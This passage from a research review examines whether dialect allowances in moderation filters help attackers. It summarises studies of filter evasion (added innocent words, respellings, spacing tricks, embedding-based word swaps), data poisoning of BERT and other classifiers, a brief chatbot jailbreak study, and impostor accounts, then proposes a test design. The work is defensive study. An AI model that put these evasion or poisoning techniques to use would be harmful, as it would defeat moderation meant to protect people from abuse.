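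| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, using the best public word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words and keeps the first that work | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests words and keeps the best | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, but a spammer with feedback could get past it with nine words. The filter gave a few words very large weights, and the spammer could identify those words by sending test messages.

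Both filters wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a rate of 5%, the filters were easier to evade. A more lenient filter leaves the spammer less of the score to cancel, as the higher threshold does in the worked example.

When the spammer could add up to 100 words to each message, the original filters missed between 63% and nearly 100% of the spam they had previously blocked. Retraining was the remedy that worked. After Lowd and Meek added examples of the altered spam to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before, with or without the added words. Once spammers overuse a good word, a retrained filter no longer counts it as evidence that a message is legitimate.

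If spammers used dialect markers as their good words, that remedy would teach the filter to count the markers against any message, including messages from people who use them every day. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews an experiment with a similar result. Spam padded with common words made a filter more likely to classify any message as spam, so it flagged more legitimate mail. The researchers who ran the experiment suggested treating a word as neutral if an attacker could easily guess that the recipient uses it. Dialect markers are easy to guess, so that rule would keep them from counting against speakers or helping imitators.

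### Misspelled spam

Spammers also respell words that would identify their messages as spam, or break those words up with spaces and punctuation. This works only until the filter has processed enough spam with the new spelling. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu judged that letter substitution and random text had not yet been very effective against statistical filters.

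Spammers can drop a spelling as soon as filters start flagging it. If it is also a dialect spelling, filters continue to penalize the speakers who use it after the spammers have moved on.

### Algospeak

Social media users call coded spelling algospeak. A user who thinks a platform penalises a word replaces it with a sound-alike, an emoji, look-alike characters or an agreed code word. The term dates from about 2021, though the practice is older. In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation.

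Many of these users mean no harm. People who support others dealing with self-harm or the aftermath of sexual violence use algospeak because they fear that automated moderation will miss the context. Nineteen TikTok creators told interviewers that the platform's moderation seemed random, often inaccurate and biased against marginalised communities. They can't see which words the platform penalises, so they may disguise some that it doesn't.

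Abusers evade filters with the same methods that some support groups use. Communities that encourage eating disorders have adopted coded terms, anti-vaccination groups on Facebook have renamed themselves after innocuous social events, and other people use code words for sexual images of children. A filter that learns to treat coded spellings as a sign of harm may therefore also flag support groups.

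This is the same statistical problem that arises when spammers and harmless writers share a dialect spelling. Algospeak, like dialect, can also mark membership of a community, but someone who uses it to get past a filter isn't claiming leniency meant for a group. The disguise works if the filter fails to recognise the word, whether or not the filter makes allowances for dialect.

A more capable model may be able to decipher algospeak. In tests published in 2024, GPT-4 often could, particularly when it had example sentences. A moderator who deciphers a word knows what the post is about, but still has to work out whether the writer is offering help or doing harm.

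### Simple disguises for hate speech

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues measured how well simple disguises work against hate speech detectors. They rebuilt seven detectors from earlier research, trained on Wikipedia comments and several Twitter collections, including the 24,783 tweets that Sap and colleagues examined. Five of the detectors processed text as a sequence of words, and two used short runs of characters.

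They then altered the hateful test messages in six ways that a program can apply. As a defence, they retrained each detector on a mixture of original and altered messages. The table shows F1 scores for one detector of each type. F1 combines the share of hateful messages caught with the share of flags that are correct, and ranges from 0 (nothing caught) to 1 (perfect). Before any alteration, the word-based detector scored 0.70 and the character-based one 0.75.

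| Disguise | Word-based | Word-based, retrained | Character-based | Character-based, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Extra spaces | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| No spaces | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common words added | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Words from harmless posts added | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

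A word-based detector does not recognize a respelled word, but a character-based detector can still recognize many of the word's short character sequences. Retraining recovered most of the lost performance, except when word-based detectors received messages without spaces. They read such a message as one long word, so retraining helps only if they have already seen that exact message.

Combining a change in spacing with one added friendly word lowered the scores of all five word-based detectors to 0.01 or less, and those of the two character-based detectors to 0.52 and 0.55. On Perspective, the same combination lowered the toxicity scores of nine insulting sentences from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37. Nine sentences are too few to estimate an evasion rate. Google had by then updated Perspective, and an earlier set of hand-made typos were less effective against it.

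Gröndahl and colleagues also point out why added words are a particular problem for this kind of filter. A message that contains hate speech is hateful even if ordinary words are added to it, but a detector that weighs the two kinds of evidence against each other counts the added words as making the message less hateful. A dialect allowance makes the same mistake if it treats dialect markers as evidence that the rest of the message is harmless.

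In one study, a gap in a detector's vocabulary looked like tolerance for unfamiliar language. Gröndahl and colleagues tested several detectors on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Most classified no more than 40% of the tweets as non-hateful. One classified 89% as non-hateful, but this apparent large improvement arose because its vocabulary lacked, on average, more than 40% of the words in a tweet, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text. Dialect spellings missing from its vocabulary could have helped a hateful message evade it, even though nobody had designed it to be lenient.

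### Replacements learned from deleted tweets

*On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) tested several of the spacing and added-word tricks on newer filters. Most had little effect on filters that first split run-together text back into words. The combined trick still reduced the share of offensive tweets caught by one filter without that step by 64 percentage points, and by 33 points after the researchers added the step. It reduced the share caught by Perspective by 38 points. A separate attack replaced letters with look-alike characters, and converting these back to standard letters cut its average effect from 37 points to 7.

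Rusert and colleagues then designed an attack that cleaning up the text can't easily reverse. It replaces offensive words with words that people on Twitter were already using in similar ways. To find such words, they collected 13 million deleted tweets and removed every tweet that any of four classifiers flagged as offensive, which left 8.5 million. They expected these to include offensive tweets that users or human moderators had caught and the classifiers had missed, though they acknowledge that some tweets may have been deleted for other reasons.

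They used the tweets to adjust a word embedding built from 2 billion general tweets. A word embedding places words close together when people use them in similar contexts. For 59 offensive words, they looked up the nearest alternatives and checked which ones Perspective would miss. The first one it would miss was, on average, the eleventh nearest before the adjustment and the third nearest after it.

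The attacker in the experiment can test word replacements on a practice filter but has to get past a different one. The next table gives the results for a public test set with 240 offensive tweets, in which the program replaced the words that most affected the practice filter's verdict. Each drop is an average over the other filters that the attacker could practise on. Because the figures count only offensive tweets, a 26-point drop means the evasion rate rose by 26 points.

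| Filter under attack | Offensive tweets caught before | Drop with general embedding | Drop with embedding from deleted tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT language model, keeps all words | 61% | 22 points | 26 points |
| BERT language model, discards common words | 69% | 37 points | 37 points |
| Three neural networks that vote | 66% | 32 points | 29 points |
| Perspective | 68% | 29 points | 27 points |
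| List of offensive words | 54% | 21 points | 16 points |

Across all versions of the attack, every filter except the word list lost between 11 and 46 points. On a second, larger test set, those filters had caught at least 93% of offensive tweets before the attacks, and they lost at least 33 points under every attack that Rusert and colleagues report. The word list lost at least 34 points.

The deleted tweets made the attack stronger against one filter, made no difference against another, and made it slightly weaker against the remaining three. Most of the damage came from having a filter to practise on and a good model of how people use words. An attacker can get such a model without collecting any evasive posts.

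The drops also overstate how much abuse would get through, because the program sometimes changed what a tweet meant. Rusert and colleagues had three readers judge each of 50 altered tweets from the second test set. By majority vote, 70% were easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals, but only 62% fully kept their meaning and another 34% kept part of it. In one case the program turned an order to be quiet into nonsense, which a filter could be right to let through.

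Some of the replacements resemble the respelled swear words that Blodgett and colleagues found among the terms most typical of their AAE category, so the experiment may include some accidental imitation of dialect. But Rusert and colleagues didn't measure dialect, and they don't describe any of the filters as making an allowance for it. The respellings could have helped because the filters recognized them less reliably than the standard forms.

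The same overlap complicates their suggested defence, which is to keep retraining filters on recent evasive posts. Retraining would teach a filter to recognise the replacements, but if AAE speakers also use some of them in harmless messages, the filter would learn a new dialect penalty unless its training data also included plenty of those messages.

### Changing the language, script or dialect

A sender who writes in a poorly supported language may not need to disguise the message. The Qwen3Guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested missed most hateful messages in romanised Hindi, although nobody had altered those messages to get past a filter.

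Code-switching could exploit a similar gap, but Gröndahl and colleagues and Rusert and colleagues ran their experiments on English text, so their results don't measure how often mixed-language messages get through.

The effect of switching between varieties of English depends on the filter. Someone who imitated AAE in the style of Kim and colleagues' rewritten prompts would have had less success evading NSFW-T than with standard English, but slightly more success evading OpenAI's moderation service.

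Chatbots that refuse harmful requests face a related problem. In a small single-author study, *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, Xu (2026) found that plain translation of requests into Chinese regional varieties barely changed how often chatbots refused.

### Impostors posing as Black Americans

In the best-documented imitation of a dialect community, which did not involve filters, Twitter accounts posing as Black women spread the hashtag #EndFathersDay in June 2014. *The Black Feminists Behind #YourSlipIsShowing* (Hampton, 2019), published in Slate, describes how Shafiqah Hudson, a Black feminist on Twitter, noticed a tweet from an unfamiliar account complaining about white women "stealing our good black mens". Hudson thought that both the grammar and the idea of Black women wanting to abolish Father's Day were too cartoonish to be real. Newsweek's *Black and Latinx People Are Primary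 Targets for Disinformation* also reports that the accounts mangled basic elements of AAE.

There were too many accounts for Hudson to point out alone. She started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing so that other Black feminists could help expose them, as Todd recounts in a podcast interview with her, *How Black women tried to save Twitter*.

Model View Culture's *Raving Amazons* and the online magazine The Outline both attribute the hoax to the anonymous message board 4chan. According to The Outline, the impostors wanted to deepen divisions between white feminists and feminists of colour and to provoke conservative pundits. AFROPUNK's *black women tried to tell you russian agent edition* (2018) quotes I'Nasah Crockett, a writer who helped uncover the campaign, as saying that the plan to set up such accounts had run for a year. The impostors used dialect to make people believe the accounts belonged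 to real Black women.

People often cite Hudson's experience as a reason to trust native speakers to spot imitation. It does support the idea, but she had other clues besides grammar. The account was unfamiliar, its opinion was implausible, and many similar accounts appeared together. A moderator who sees a single message has none of that context. The reports also rely heavily on Hudson's own recollections, and they can describe only the impostors that somebody noticed.

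Looking for impostors can also harm real speakers. Model View Culture reproduces a since-deleted 4chan comment whose writer was delighted that the search was now casting suspicion on genuine accounts.

A word-based dialect detector would probably be easier to fool than Hudson was. Because Blodgett's detector ignores word order, a sentence that no AAE speaker would write can get a high AAE score if it contains enough of the right spellings. Grammar mistakes that give an impostor away to a native speaker may not affect the score.

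Russian operators later posed as Black Americans to influence the 2016 US election. The Outline says that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran such campaigns, weaponised the tactics of the 2014 hoax. AFROPUNK says that Russian agents used accounts including Black Matters US on Instagram and Blacktivist on Facebook to manipulate Black voters. Both articles say the operators targeted voters, but both are commentary that repeats other people's findings, so they are weaker evidence than an official investigation. The reports of mangled dialect concern the 2014 accounts, and the Russian operators may have written more convincingly.

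### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt the examples that a filter learns from, a tactic called data poisoning. In experiments with SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable.

In *Beyond Detection*, Yueqing Liang, Payani and colleagues (2023) designed FABLE, a poisoning attack that targets a group. They imagined an attacker who impersonates members of a marginalised group to pollute the training data. In the experiment, they edited the data directly, inserting a trigger word into some of the minority group's harmless comments and changing the labels on those comments to "abusive". A classifier trained on this data should associate both the trigger and the group with abuse.

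Their main measure is the gap between the groups in the share of comments flagged:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}(\hat{Y}\mid A=1) - \mathbb{E}(\hat{Y}\mid A=0)\,\right|$$

Here Ŷ = 1 means the classifier flags a comment, and A = 1 marks the minority group. The researchers tested two standard classifiers and one that used adversarial debiasing, a training method that, like Xia and colleagues' approach, is meant to stop a classifier from relying on group membership. One dataset grouped comments by race and the other by gender.

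| Dataset and classifier | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: support vector machine | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | 75.0% | 65.7% |
| Race: BERT | 1.5 points | 2.0 points | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| Race: adversarial debiasing | 1.1 points | 11.2 points | 72.7% | 70.7% |
| Gender: support vector machine | 12.2 points | 16.0 points | 87.9% | 84.5% |
| Gender: BERT | 6.6 points | 8.4 points | 89.0% | 83.8% |
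| Gender: adversarial debiasing | 10.8 points | 19.2 points | 87.3% | 75.2% |

The gap grew in every case, and by far the most in the classifier trained to be fair. Fairness training depends on accurate labels for harm and for group membership. An attacker who can falsify the harm labels for one group can therefore make that training harm the people it is supposed to protect.

The results for race need some caution. About 73% of the comments in that dataset were harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would have been about as accurate as these classifiers were before the attack. The measure combines harmless and abusive comments, so it doesn't give the change in false positive rates. It also ignores direction, so the gap alone can't confirm that the classifiers became harsher on the minority, although that follows from how the researchers changed the labels.

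An imitator who wanted more leniency would have to do the reverse and get the group's abusive messages labelled harmless. Liang and colleagues tried this as a comparison on the race data with the debiased classifier. The gap rose to 3.6 points, much less than the 11.2 points from the main attack. Again, the figure doesn't show which group gained, and neither dataset was sorted by dialect.

The harsher version may be the more practical threat to dialect speakers. If a platform trains its filter on user reports, a coordinated group could report harmless dialect messages as abusive. That is an inference from the experiment, since FABLE changed labels in a fixed dataset and didn't test a reporting system.

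### Where an allowance was involved

| Tactic | What it exploits | Any dialect allowance? |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent words added to spam | Any filter that weighs good words against bad ones | No |
| Misspelling, altered spacing, algospeak | Any filter that fails to recognise a disguised word | None needed |
| Replacements learned from Twitter | Any filter that knows one word better than its substitute | None described |
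| Poorly supported languages and scripts | A coverage gap | None needed |
| Fake Black accounts in 2014 and 2016 | People's trust in the supposed speaker | No filter to evade |
| FABLE | Control over training data | No, though one classifier had fairness training |

None of these tactics relied on filters being lenient towards dialect. The closest case to someone exploiting such leniency is the apparent parody of Black speech in Halevy and colleagues' error analysis, but its writer probably wasn't trying to evade a filter.

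This is weak evidence that allowances are safe. A spammer who can get past a filter by adding nine words has no reason to imitate a dialect, and nobody can exploit an allowance that an operator hasn't introduced. The simple tactics also have known remedies, such as retraining and restoring the spaces between words. As operators adopt these remedies, attackers will have fewer easy ways through, and allowances could add more to the evasion rate than they did before.

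## Testing whether the adjusted filter is easier to fool

Most documented attackers got past filters that made no allowance for dialect, so their success shows little about how much an allowance would help an attacker. An operator has to test the adjusted filter directly. Research on other classifiers is mixed. One group of researchers argues that making a classifier fairer also makes it easier to fool, while another found that training a toxicity filter to withstand attacks made it fairer.

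### Why fairness might weaken a classifier

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that fairness pushes a classifier's decision boundary towards the examples it has to classify. In a filter the boundary is the threshold, and a message that scores just above it needs only a small change to get through. They split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

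$$\text{robust error}(\epsilon) = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}(\epsilon)$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered examples that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can make it get wrong with a change no larger than ε.

Their argument uses two equally common classes whose values lie on a single scale and follow bell curves. The lower class has mean μ₋ and a standard deviation of 1. The upper class has mean μ₊ and a larger standard deviation, K. The classifier assigns everything above a threshold θ to the upper class. Tran and colleagues define fairness as accuracy parity, which means that every group has the same overall error rate, and to keep the mathematics simple they treat the two classes as the two groups. The fair threshold is then the point where both classes have equal error rates:

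$$\theta_f = \mu_- + \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{K+1}$$

The most accurate threshold, θ*, is where the two curves cross. It lies further from the narrow class, because the wide class has few members near the boundary and raising the threshold costs few extra errors there. An attacker in effect moves each curve a distance ε towards the other. That raises the steep curve at the old crossing point more than the flat one, so the most robust threshold, θ_r, is further still from the narrow class. Theorem 6.1 gives the order, provided that K and ε aren't too large:

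$$\mu_- + \epsilon \le \theta_f \le \theta^* \le \theta_r \le \mu_+ - \epsilon$$

The table shows this calculation for means of 0 and 3, K = 2, and an attacker who can shift any example by 0.5 (illustrative numbers).

| Threshold | Average error, no attack | Narrow class, under attack | Wide class, under attack | Average error, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (1.00) | 15.9% | 30.9% | 22.7% | 26.8% |
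| Most accurate (1.42) | 14.6% | 17.9% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Most robust (1.74) | 15.3% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The fair threshold has the highest average error under attack, as the theory predicts. But that average includes both kinds of mistakes, and someone trying to get past a filter benefits only when it misses a harmful message. If the harmful messages are the wide class, the fair threshold misses 22.7% of them under attack, compared with 29.4% for the most accurate threshold, so it is harder to evade. If they are the narrow class, the fair threshold is much easier to evade (30.9% against 17.9%). The theorem alone therefore doesn't settle whether fairness helps people who send harmful messages.

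It also has little to do with dialect. When the groups are the classes, fairness means equal error rates on harmless and harmful messages, whoever wrote them. Accuracy parity is also a weaker standard than equalised odds, since a filter can meet it by flagging more harmless messages in one dialect and missing more harmful ones in another. Tran and colleagues did find the effect in larger neural networks, but these classified pictures of faces, clothing and everyday objects, not text. The fair versions had boundary errors up to 9% higher than the ordinary ones. Capping the loss on any one example during training reduced the problem, because badly misclassified examples could no longer shift the boundary as far.

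Distance to the boundary is still a useful way to think about a dialect allowance. In the worked example with bell curves, harmful messages from real dialect speakers score 4 on average. If a speaker disguises such a message and lowers its score by 1, it gets past the original threshold of 2 about 16% of the time and the adjusted threshold of 3 half the time. This large increase only brings the rate level with that of harmful standard messages, half of which already get past their threshold of 2 with the same disguise. The allowance removes an extra margin of safety that existed only because the filter penalised dialect. Imitators, who start from a standard message, are a separate problem.

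### Training a filter against word swaps

Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, tested whether making toxic-comment filters harder to fool also makes them fairer. They trained the filters for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no combination of word swaps from a fixed list, mostly synonyms, will change how the filter classifies a message.

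Testing every combination is impractical. A message with ten words that each have eight substitutes has about 3.5 billion versions. The training method, interval bound propagation, instead treats each word and its substitutes as a region in a word embedding and calculates an upper limit on the loss that any point in the region could cause. Training then minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{ordinary loss} + \lambda\cdot\text{worst-case limit}$$

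where λ rises gradually from 0 to 0.8.

The comments were labelled with the genders and sexual orientations they mentioned. For each identity, Pruksachatkun and colleagues took the difference between the filter's false positive rate on comments mentioning that identity and its overall false positive rate, did the same for detection rates, and added up all the differences. A total of 0 means the filter satisfies equalised odds. In the table, AUC is the probability that the filter gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. Certified accuracy is the share of comments that the filter classifies correctly and is guaranteed to keep classifying correctly after any of the listed swaps.

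| Training | AUC | Equalised-odds gap | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.957 | 0.508 | 0.270 |
| Certified robustness | 0.913 | 0.184 | 0.934 |
| Fairness: reweighted examples | 0.955 | 0.505 | 0.214 |
| Fairness: debiased word embeddings | 0.951 | 0.525 | 0.404 |
| Fairness: adversarial debiasing | 0.955 | 0.491 | 0.644 |
| Certified robustness and reweighting | 0.889 | 0.165 | 0.942 |

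Training for robustness narrowed the fairness gap far more than any of the fairness methods did, but also lowered AUC somewhat. This may be because a filter trained this way can't depend so heavily on particular words. Pruksachatkun and colleagues examined 488 comments that the ordinary filter had wrongly flagged and the robust one had classified correctly. Gender words appeared 37 times among the five most influential words for the ordinary filter, and 23 times for the robust one.

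However, some of the improvement may come from the filter flagging very little. Only about 8% of the comments in this collection are toxic, so a filter that never flagged anything would have a certified accuracy of about 92% and a fairness gap of 0. The robust filter's certified accuracy was 93.4%, and the false-positive part of its gap fell from 0.197 to 0.005. Its AUC shows that its scores still separate toxic from harmless comments fairly well, but AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't measure how many comments the filter flags. Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have equal detection rates because it detects nothing, but their main results don't include the detection rates themselves.

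A second experiment is harder to explain in this way. It used BERT, a larger language model, and another certified method, which randomly swaps words during training. The gap fell from 0.553 to 0.286, certified accuracy rose from 0.950 to 0.967, and AUC hardly changed (0.914 and 0.918). False positive rates still differed noticeably between identities, so this filter must have been flagging a fair number of comments.

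With the three fairness methods, certified accuracy fell from 0.270 to 0.214 in one case and rose to 0.644 in another. None of the methods made the filter much fairer, so the results can't show how successful fairness training affects robustness, and they don't refute Tran and colleagues. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Chang and others, which found that equalised odds conflicted with robustness on data about reoffending and income.

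These results don't transfer directly to dialect. The toxicity experiments grouped comments by the people they mentioned, not by who wrote them. The guarantee also covers only the listed swaps, and a list of synonyms doesn't include dialect respellings or changes in grammar such as habitual "be".

Resistance to attackers also differs from stability when the data changes, although researchers call both "robustness". In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) trained toxicity filters on comments in which toxicity and mentions of a group, such as Black people, went together 80% or 90% of the time. In the test comments, they went together only 10% of the time. A training method that looks for patterns that hold across different sets of comments raised accuracy on the test comments from 48.2% to 58.1%. It also cut the average gap in error rates between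 comments that mentioned Black people and those that didn't from 49.6 points to 29.8. But Adragna and colleagues found that the filter had learned to rely on comment length, which may be a stable signal across forums but is easy for anyone to change.

### What a strong attack does to an ordinary filter

An operator also needs to know how easily the filter fails before adjustment. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked four toxicity classifiers that had no dialect allowance, using a program that chose word substitutions based on each model's internal calculations (*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, 2025). The classifiers correctly classified 78% to 86% of unaltered messages and at most 0.21% of altered ones.

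The second of these figures appears to cover only messages on which the attack had succeeded, so it would be close to zero for any filter. The attack's overall success rate is more informative, and it ranged from 33% to 69% depending on the classifier. The attacker also had full access to the model, which few spammers have. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga gave the altered messages to Llama Guard 2, a larger moderation model, between 2% and 15% of its correct verdicts changed. With direct access to Llama Guard 2, the attack succeeded 80% of the time.

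Accuracy under attack also differs from an evasion rate because it falls when an attack makes the filter flag a harmless comment, which doesn't help someone trying to get a harmful message through. For two of the classifiers, the program attacked 7,400 comments, of which 583 were toxic. Against one of these classifiers, it succeeded on 5,026 comments, so at least 4,443 of its successes made the filter flag a harmless comment.

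The same confusion makes one proposed repair look better than it is. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off attention heads, the components a language model uses to relate words to each other. Switching off a single head raised one classifier's accuracy on successfully attacked comments by 70 points and barely lowered its accuracy on ordinary comments. They then switched off two heads and varied the share of toxic comments in the test.

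| Share of test comments that are toxic | Accuracy regained on attacked comments | Accuracy lost on unaltered comments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 48.6 points | 19.5 points |
| 90% | 9.9 points | 36.9 points |

These figures lie almost on straight lines. Extending the lines to a test with only toxic comments gives a gain of about zero and a loss of about 41 points. This means the repair stopped the filter from flagging harmless comments that the program had altered, but the filter caught no more of the altered toxic comments and missed many more of the unaltered ones. The repair mostly made the filter more lenient. When a test reports one accuracy figure for harmless and harmful messages together, a more lenient filter can appear to be a more resistant one.

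### A test for added evasion

A limited search found no published experiment that ran imitated dialect through a filter with and without a dialect allowance. The paired prompts of Kim and colleagues come closest. An operator could adapt their method by adding messages from real speakers and comparing two versions of the filter that differ only in the allowance. Both versions need to process five sets of messages.

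| Messages | Who writes them | What a change in the results measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, standard English | Ordinary users | Side effects on people who don't use the dialect |
| Harmless, dialect | Speakers | Wrongful flags that the allowance prevents |
| Harmful, standard English | Ordinary users | Side effects on attackers who don't imitate |
| Harmful, dialect | Speakers | Protection lost by people who receive abuse in the dialect |
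| The harmful standard messages, rewritten in imitated dialect | Outsiders and language models | What imitators gain |

In-group readers should label the messages, as they would when measuring false positives. Someone also has to check that the imitations are still harmful, since rewriting can change a message's meaning, as it did in Rusert and colleagues' experiment. For each message, the operator should record the harm score, the dialect detector's estimate and what finally happened to it. The operator can then tell whether an imitation failed because the detector rejected it or because its dialect markers raised the harm score.

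The operator can then calculate added evasion from the results:

$$A = \max_s E_{\text{after}}(s) - \max_s E_{\text{before}}(s)$$

Here s is a way of writing the message, and E(s) is the share of harmful messages written that way that get through the filter. The following test results are hypothetical.

| How the attacker writes | Evasion without the allowance | Evasion with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 16% | 16% |
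| Imitated dialect | 9% | 20% |

The evasion rate for imitated dialect rises by 11 points, but added evasion is only 4 points because an attacker facing the original filter would have used standard English. The test should also include the filter's other known weaknesses, alone and combined with dialect, since one of them may be the attacker's best option.

If the operator tests many styles of imitation and picks the one that does best, its measured evasion rate will tend to be too high. Suppose ten styles all have a true evasion rate of 16%, and the operator tests each on 200 messages. By luck alone, the best of the ten will appear to evade the filter about 20% of the time. The operator can avoid this by using half the messages to find the best style and the other half to measure it. The people who write the imitations should also see the filter's verdicts and have a fixed number of attempts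 to improve, because Lowd and Meek's spammers needed far fewer added words when they had feedback.

Rewriting a message changes more than its dialect, so the test needs controls. One is to have the same person or model rewrite the message in standard English. Another is Kim and colleagues' typo test, which they repeated with five random sets of typos.

That control matters for OpenAI's moderation service, whose detection of harmful content was 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English than in standard English. Typos of matching strength lowered detection by 2.8 points, so more than half of the drop could come from the filter reacting to any unusual text. For AAE, typos accounted for 1.2 points of the 3.1-point drop. NSFW-T missed more harmful prompts when they contained typos but caught more when they were in AAE.

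### How many messages the test needs

Suppose the operator wants to distinguish an evasion rate of 16% from one of 20%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are really equal and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With separate messages in each arm of the test, the number needed per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.134 + 0.160)}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}450$$

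The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks.

| Evasion rates to distinguish | Messages per arm |
|---|---|
| 16% and 31% | about 120 |
| 16% and 26% | about 260 |
| 16% and 20% | about 1,450 |
| 16% and 18% | about 5,530 |

An operator who can collect only a few hundred harmful messages can detect a seriously exploitable allowance but not a slightly exploitable one.

Pairing the messages can reduce the number needed. Each imitation is a rewrite of a standard message, so the operator can check whether rewriting changes the filter's verdict. Kim and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same verdict and tests whether the changes go mostly one way. If 6% of messages are caught in standard form but pass when rewritten, and 2% do the reverse, about 390 pairs are enough to detect the 4-point difference. If the figures are 12% and 8%, the difference is the same but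 the test needs about 980 pairs.

Making many versions of a few messages doesn't help nearly as much as adding new messages. Ten imitations of each of 145 messages make 1,450 texts, but the filter will often classify all ten versions of a message the same way. If the correlation between those classifications is 0.5, the texts contain about as much information as 260 independent messages.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the allowance is safe. If both arms have 1,450 messages and a measured evasion rate of 16%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.7 to +2.7 percentage points. A better test is to decide in advance how much added evasion is acceptable, then check whether the whole interval lies below that figure.

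### How machine-made dialect can mislead the test

Using a language model to write the imitated messages is reasonable, because attackers can use the same models. It is much riskier to use one for the messages that are supposed to represent real speakers, even though collecting more than a thousand harmful messages from dialect speakers is slow.

In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to write interviews and tweets in AAE and compared the grammar with that of 272 real interviews and a sample of real tweets. The table shows how often two features appeared per 10,000 interview sentences.

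| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Multiple negatives | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |

A word-based dialect detector would probably recognise Gemma's version more reliably than real AAE, since Gemma uses "ain't" three times as often as people do. A test built on that text could therefore overstate how much the allowance helps real speakers. The detector might miss much of GPT-4o-mini's version, which would lead the operator to underestimate the benefit.

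Dunlap and McCoy found that the interviews often described poverty, gangs and neighbourhood violence, and repeated the same phrases across stories. A filter that reacts to words about violence may give these texts higher harm scores, which an operator could mistake for a dialect penalty. A model asked to rewrite existing messages has less freedom to invent such content, though it can still add some.

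Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, got a more favourable result. They had 228 Black Americans judge short passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The raters found the models' AAE about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and they didn't consider it mocking or offensive. The two studies are compatible because Sandoval and colleagues gave the models two to five real examples of AAE to follow, which Dunlap and McCoy did not. Their raters also saw only short passages, and a model's overuse of "ain't" only becomes apparent over many sentences. An operator should therefore assume that an attacker with a language model and a few real examples can write a single message in dialect that in-group readers will accept as genuine.

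Rule-based tools offer more control. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends converting text into a dialect with software that researchers have validated, such as Multi-VALUE. This tool inserts grammatical features from a database in which 84 linguists recorded 235 features across 51 varieties of English. Speakers of several of the dialects checked whether its output was grammatical. The paper stresses that the tool isn't perfect, and a grammatical sentence can still be one that nobody would write. But an operator could use a tool like this to add one feature at a time and measure how much each raises or lowers the harm score, which would help identify the markers an imitator would choose.

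Kim and colleagues' dataset has less obvious problems of the same kind. The model that rewrote their prompts refused some of them, and they kept only the harmful prompts that it rewrote in all five dialects. If it refused the worst ones, the remaining set is milder than what a filter receives in practice. They also measured how similar each rewrite was to its original. The harmless Chicano English rewrites, which NSFW-T over-flagged most, averaged only 0.61, compared with 0.56 for two different harmless prompts from the same category. Translating these rewrites back into standard English suggested that their meaning had survived, so the similarity measure may handle dialect badly, but the rewrites may also have changed more than the dialect.

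Training on machine-made dialect can make the test too easy. When Kim and colleagues retrained a filter on equal amounts of all six varieties, the gap in false positives disappeared and accuracy reached almost 100%. But the same model had written the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so real speakers' messages would be a harder test. The harmless prompts also came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate collection, so the filter could do well just by learning to tell the two sources apart.

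Sandoval and colleagues cite earlier research that found some of the AAE on social media comes from non-Black people copying or mocking it. If an operator uses a dialect detector to collect AAE from social media, some of these imitations will end up in the speakers' sets, and the test will underestimate the difference between speakers and imitators. The operator can avoid this by recruiting speakers to write or donate messages.

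## Designs that aim to keep both fairness and resistance

A separate dialect threshold is easy to exploit because the sender's words trigger it. An operator can instead undo disguises before scoring, train the filter to judge dialect correctly, use evidence that is harder to fake than spelling, or send doubtful messages to people who know the dialect. A limited search found no test of any of these designs against imitated dialect, so the conclusions below about imitators are mostly inferences from how each design works.

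### Undoing disguises before scoring

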